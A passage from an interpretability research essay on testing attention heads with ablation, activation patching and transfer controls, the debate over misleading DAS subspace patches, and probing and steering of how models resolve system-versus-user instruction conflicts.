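Qwen's clock-time task shows how a head can do well on the first three tests and fail the fourth. The first row of the table covers all five heads together, and the other rows cover only the leading head, head 0 in layer 0.

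| Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the five heads | 1.875 nats of damage | At most 0.486 on any other task |
| Restore the leading head's output in the prompt | 82% of its damage repaired | 6% when restored in the answer |
| Move the leading head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt | Source's answer gains 1.209 nats | 1.338 from a source with the same operation |

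The set has the highest selectivity of the 18, at 1.875 − 0.486 = 1.389. But the transfer made the source's answer about 3.4 times as likely, and the control, which left the operation unchanged, made it about 3.8 times as likely. Impossible times in the same format also became more likely. The head's output evidently carried much of the source prompt rather than a separate instruction to add. This is less surprising for a head in the first layer, because its only input is the tokens.

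Quirke's main table lists eight heads or sets of heads whose output in the prompt repaired most of their damage. None of the eight transferred an operation cleanly. Some had almost no effect, one lowered the score of the source's answer, and the others did no better than their controls.

### How far the negative result goes

Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the 15 combinations that excluded factual questions. The earlier transfer results also lack a complete set of confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. The argument depends only on there being no clear advantage over the control.

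A failed transfer might also mean that the method can't detect a portable state. To check, Quirke tested the method on states known to transfer. In Qwen, adding a direction that represents a task raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't state the task. When the prompt named the opposite task, adding the same direction never overrode the prompt. The head transfers also had to overcome an explicit instruction, so this control doesn't show that the method would have detected a portable state in those transfers.

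The other check used a small transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state that represented the operation. Adding the corresponding direction changed the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random direction of the same size. This state was in the residual stream of a toy model, not in the output of an attention head in a chat model.

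Quirke then tried a direction for "add" or "subtract" in Qwen on problems of the form $(a\pm b)\times c$. A probe could read the operation easily, but steering produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 trials in each direction. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which 32 failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{32}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.109$$

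This rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer, but Qwen might still have a portable state for the operation, spread over several heads or stored in MLP layers.

### A transfer test for speaker roles

The same design would suit a head that seems to carry the request for the user's name. In the source conversation, Ana asks "What is my name?" In the target conversation, the assistant says "My name is Tom", and the user says "My name is Eva" and then asks "What is your name?", so the right answer is Tom. The researcher replaces the head's output at the last position of the target with its output at the last position of the source.

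| Answer after the transfer | Likely content of the head's output |
|---|---|
| Eva | A request for the user's name |
| Ana | The name itself |
| Tom | The position of the first introduction, or nothing that affects this answer |

The last row is ambiguous, so the researcher should repeat the transfer with Eva introduced first. If the answer changes to Eva only in this order, the head carries a position.

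The same-computation control uses Ana's question "What is your name?" as the source, which should leave the answer as Tom. If this source raises Eva's score as much as the "my" question did, the head carries something broader than the pronoun's meaning. A head that only copies names should fail this test even if it is essential for the answer.

### What each control rules out

Removing any five heads might harm a model, so a study should compare the selected heads with random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers. In the combinations that Quirke audited, removing the selected heads damaged their task far more than removing random sets did. However, probes on random heads from the same layers were at least as accurate as probes on the selected heads, so high probe accuracy is little evidence that the selected heads are distinctive.

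Testing the model on other tasks shows whether removing heads harms one ability or the model in general. In Mistral, removing the top five arithmetic heads worsened performance by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and 0.953 nats on another task. Removing a single head in the first layer worsened arithmetic by 0.877 nats, more than removing any other selected arithmetic head in the three models, but it worsened another task by almost as much. Without the comparison, this head would have looked like the most important arithmetic head in the study.

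A result can also depend on the format of the prompt or how the researcher scores the answer. One Qwen head affected the probability of right answers much more in arithmetic than in other tasks. But when Qwen wrote out its answers, removing the head spoiled 9.2% of them in arithmetic and 10.0% in the other task it affected most. A researcher testing a conversational head should vary the chat template, the labels in a transcript and the wording of the question. A head that matters in only one template may be responding to that template's special tokens.

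Repeating training with different random seeds can show whether a circuit is an accident of one run. In Quirke's toy experiment, all three models learned addition and subtraction perfectly, but only one formed the compact state. A researcher who had trained only that model could have mistaken the state for a normal part of the solution. Chat models are rarely available in versions that differ only by seed, so studies usually compare different model families. If a circuit doesn't replicate across families, the cause could be the architecture, the data or chance.

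### Dormant pathways

Even with these controls, a patch may produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The three-unit network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed how this can happen. Makelov, Lange and Nanda also explain the general case, for a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction $v$ of length 1 so that replacing a state's component along $v$ changes the answer. Patching from state $h_A$ into state $h_B$ gives

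$$h_B\leftarrow h_B+\big[v\cdot(h_A-h_B)\big]\,v$$

Suppose $v=(d+q)/\sqrt2$, where $d$ and $q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The two prompts differ along $d$, but later layers ignore it, so the next weight matrix gives $Wd=0$. The prompts have the same value along $q$, but a change there would affect the output. The patch then changes the layer's output by

$$\frac12\big[d\cdot(h_A-h_B)\big]\,Wq$$

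The patch uses a difference that normally has no effect to set how far it pushes the state along a direction that normally doesn't vary. MLP layers have many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 internal values but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 internal dimensions don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position of the names in the name-copying task, one in the MLP of layer 8 and the other in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the aim of the patch.

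| What the patch replaces | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the part doesn't affect the queries of the three name movers. The patches there had similar effects, as we would expect if the direction carries the position. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part that doesn't reach later layers, and replacing the whole state slightly helped the model choose the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch in the MLP is poor evidence of anything the model learned.

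### The published reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that natural states often vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful description of a state may include some of that variation. They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part can therefore reject a sound direction. They demonstrate this in the three-unit network, where the sound direction is $(0,0,1)$ and the part of it that affects the output is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. If the original input is 1 and the patched one is 5, a patch along the sound direction gives an output of 5, compared with only 1.8 along the smaller vector.

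The result in this example depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching along it. This gives a vector of about $(0,0.89,0.45)$ and a patched output of 5, so the sound direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because a network with a single output number has only one direction that matters. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in a layer like GPT-2's, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

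Wu and colleagues' objection about effect size is stronger. The MLP patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate a tiny change. For instance, the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's initial preference was much stronger than that, at about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces those odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, which is substantial for one component in a circuit where several heads contribute.

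Makelov and colleagues also reported an illusion in an experiment on how models recall facts. Wu and colleagues object that this experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may not work for any other fact. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the name-copying experiment, which used new names and sentences for testing.

The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues also found that intervening on a direction in the residual stream changed the answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for a direction in the MLP. The teams disagree about whether a direction that works only through disconnected variation is evidence about the model. It is evidence of what the network can do under intervention. Patching the whole state is better evidence of what the MLP normally does, and that did not change the answer.

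### How often patches take the wrong route

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often create states outside the range of natural ones. Suppose natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway. Harm also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that never reaches the output can still give a false picture of an intermediate layer. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

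In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often patches use hidden pathways by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The planted units were inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when a patch pushed the state beyond its normal range. Switching the units off then showed which successful patches had relied on them.

The models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS trained directions on a model with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of its successful patches relied mainly on those pathways. The distance between patched and natural states didn't identify these cases. By the usual measures, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than the other successful patches.

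Liu and Chen therefore examine the layers after the patch. They limit each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and calculate the share of a typical preference that disappears:

$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{limited}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|D_{\text{natural}}|}$$

If a patch gives $D=4$, the limits reduce $D$ to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3, the score is 1. A patch that uses only normal activity scores zero.

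In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a verb-agreement task when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. The problem therefore seems rare in ordinary use and more common when the search excludes those directions. These rates may be too low, because the detection method often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural.

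Patching a head's whole output is safer than training a direction inside it, because the output comes from a real run. But the other heads still have their outputs from the original run, so the combination may never occur naturally.

### Instruction conflicts and the role of the channel

Work on conflicting instructions applies these controls to something closer to conversation. When the system asks for JSON and the user asks for plain text, a model may follow the system because of its role or because its instruction came first. Balp-Straffon and colleagues separated the two by also putting both instructions in one user message. Their measure of the role's effect is

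$$\text{SAD}=P(\text{system's instruction wins})-P(\text{first instruction wins in one user message})$$

This difference was +0.45 for Gemma-4-31B, so the system role gave an instruction extra weight. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.29, so the first instruction did better inside a user message than in the system message. Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure. Its template has no separate system role, so the difference should be near zero, and it was +0.02.

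The same team's probes predicted which instruction would win, but they didn't generalise well across positions or categories of constraint. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained at the end of the system message was no better than chance at other positions, and vice versa. In Qwen, probes trained on one category of constraint averaged 68% accuracy within that category and 50%, or chance, on the others. A probe that is accurate on one kind of conflict may therefore not have found a general signal that the system instruction will win.

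The best-separating direction also barely steered Llama-3.1-8B, and a small example shows how that can happen. The method behind it divides the difference between two groups of states by the variation within each group:

$$v=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{system}}-\mu_{\text{user}})$$

Suppose one coordinate affects the answer, differs by 2 on average between the groups and has a variance of 4 within each. Another has no effect on the answer, differs by 0.2 and has a variance of 0.01. The formula gives $(2/4,\ 0.2/0.01)=(0.5,\ 20)$. This direction separates the groups well because the second coordinate varies so little within each group, but adding it to a state hardly changes the coordinate that affects the answer. The study doesn't establish whether this is why its direction failed.

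The direction that worked was an average over four conflicts. At a strength where it raised compliance with the system to 39.5%, the four separate directions reached only 11% to 26%. Even at its best strength, the average had almost no effect in two of the eight test conditions. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also had to exclude incoherent text. One direction seemed to produce 27.6% compliance, but 98.3% of its responses were repetitive loops. The automatic scorer for the present tense checked only that a response had no past-tense verbs, so it wrongly accepted one written in the future tense.

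The steering evidence covers one model and four conflicts about format and style. It shows that the average direction affects which instruction the model follows, but not that the direction represents the system role. A direct test would be to add the direction when both instructions are in one user message. If it still favoured the first instruction as strongly, its effect would depend on the order or content of the instructions, not their roles.

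### System authority and social authority

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between social authorities. In the social version, the user's message contained both instructions, one attributed to a higher authority and the other to a lower one. The pairs were a CEO and an intern, *Nature* and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority. For each kind of conflict, Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict which instruction the model would obey.

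The directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another, but the direction for system–user conflicts had a cosine similarity near zero with all three. Zeng concludes that the model represents social and system–user conflicts in separate subspaces. The result suggests that the signal for chat roles isn't a general signal for authority.

Format could explain the low similarity between the system–user conflicts and the social conflicts, because only the system–user conflicts split the instructions between two messages. Low similarity is also weak evidence by itself, because the three kinds of probe that Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted to the same outcomes had average similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30. Zeng used only one kind of probe, and the similarity among the social conflicts shows that the method can detect overlap, but those conflicts shared a layout. A better test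 would put the CEO's instruction in the system message and the intern's in the user message, then repeat with the two instructions swapped.

The model usually obeyed the majority but not the system, so Zeng tried to transfer that obedience to system–user conflicts. Zeng subtracted the average state in system–user conflicts from the average state in majority–minority conflicts and added the difference to new system–user prompts. The test question was about the capital of China. One role asked for an answer of fewer than five words, and the other asked for more than 30.

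The answers became shorter whichever role had asked for a short answer. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role. A simpler explanation is that the direction shortens answers, since following the other instruction would have made them longer. When the system asked for the short answer, a random direction of the same size also shortened responses at high strengths. With only one question reported, the experiment isn't good evidence of a state specific to the system role.

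### Whether specificity is the right demand

A language model may have few parts that serve only conversation. An induction head can continue a repeated phrase in a chat, a novel or a list, and a head that copies a person's name in a chat can probably copy names elsewhere too. If conversation depends on general-purpose heads like these, a search for heads that are highly selective for conversation may find nothing, even if it covers every part of the mechanism.

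A selectivity score also can't measure reuse. Quirke reports that no two tasks shared the same top five heads in any of the three models, which seems to count against shared parts. But for two tasks A and B, the formula implies

$$s_A\le\Delta_A-\Delta_B,\qquad s_B\le\Delta_B-\Delta_A,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s_A+s_B\le0$$

A head can't have positive selectivity for both tasks, so if each list includes only heads with positive selectivity for its own task, the lists can't overlap, even if the tasks use many of the same heads. To measure reuse, a researcher should rank the heads for each task by damage alone and compare those lists.

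Without a comparison task to test for specificity, almost any head the model needs for reading text would count as a conversational head. For example, disabling one first-layer Mistral head damaged arithmetic and another task almost equally, and would probably damage conversation as well.

To show that a head tracks speakers, we need to show that removing it does more damage in the chat and the story than in name copying. The damage needn't differ between the chat and the story. If the persona selection model is right that the Assistant is one of many characters the model can simulate, we should expect both to use the same heads. We need to show more damage in the chat than in the story only if we claim that the head is specific to the chat template or to the special status of the model's own messages.

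Specificity may also belong to a connection and not to the head. A researcher can test this with path patching. In this table, again with invented numbers, the copying head retrieves the name and receives information from a head that reads role tags:

| Part changed | Damage in chat | Damage in story | Damage in name copying | Selectivity for chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
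| Its input from the role-tag head | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The copying head's input from the role-tag head would pass a test of specificity, although the copying head itself would not. This connection still has to be tested against the control with random sending heads. It should also work with new names, wordings and templates. A second training run should produce a similar connection, though perhaps between different heads.
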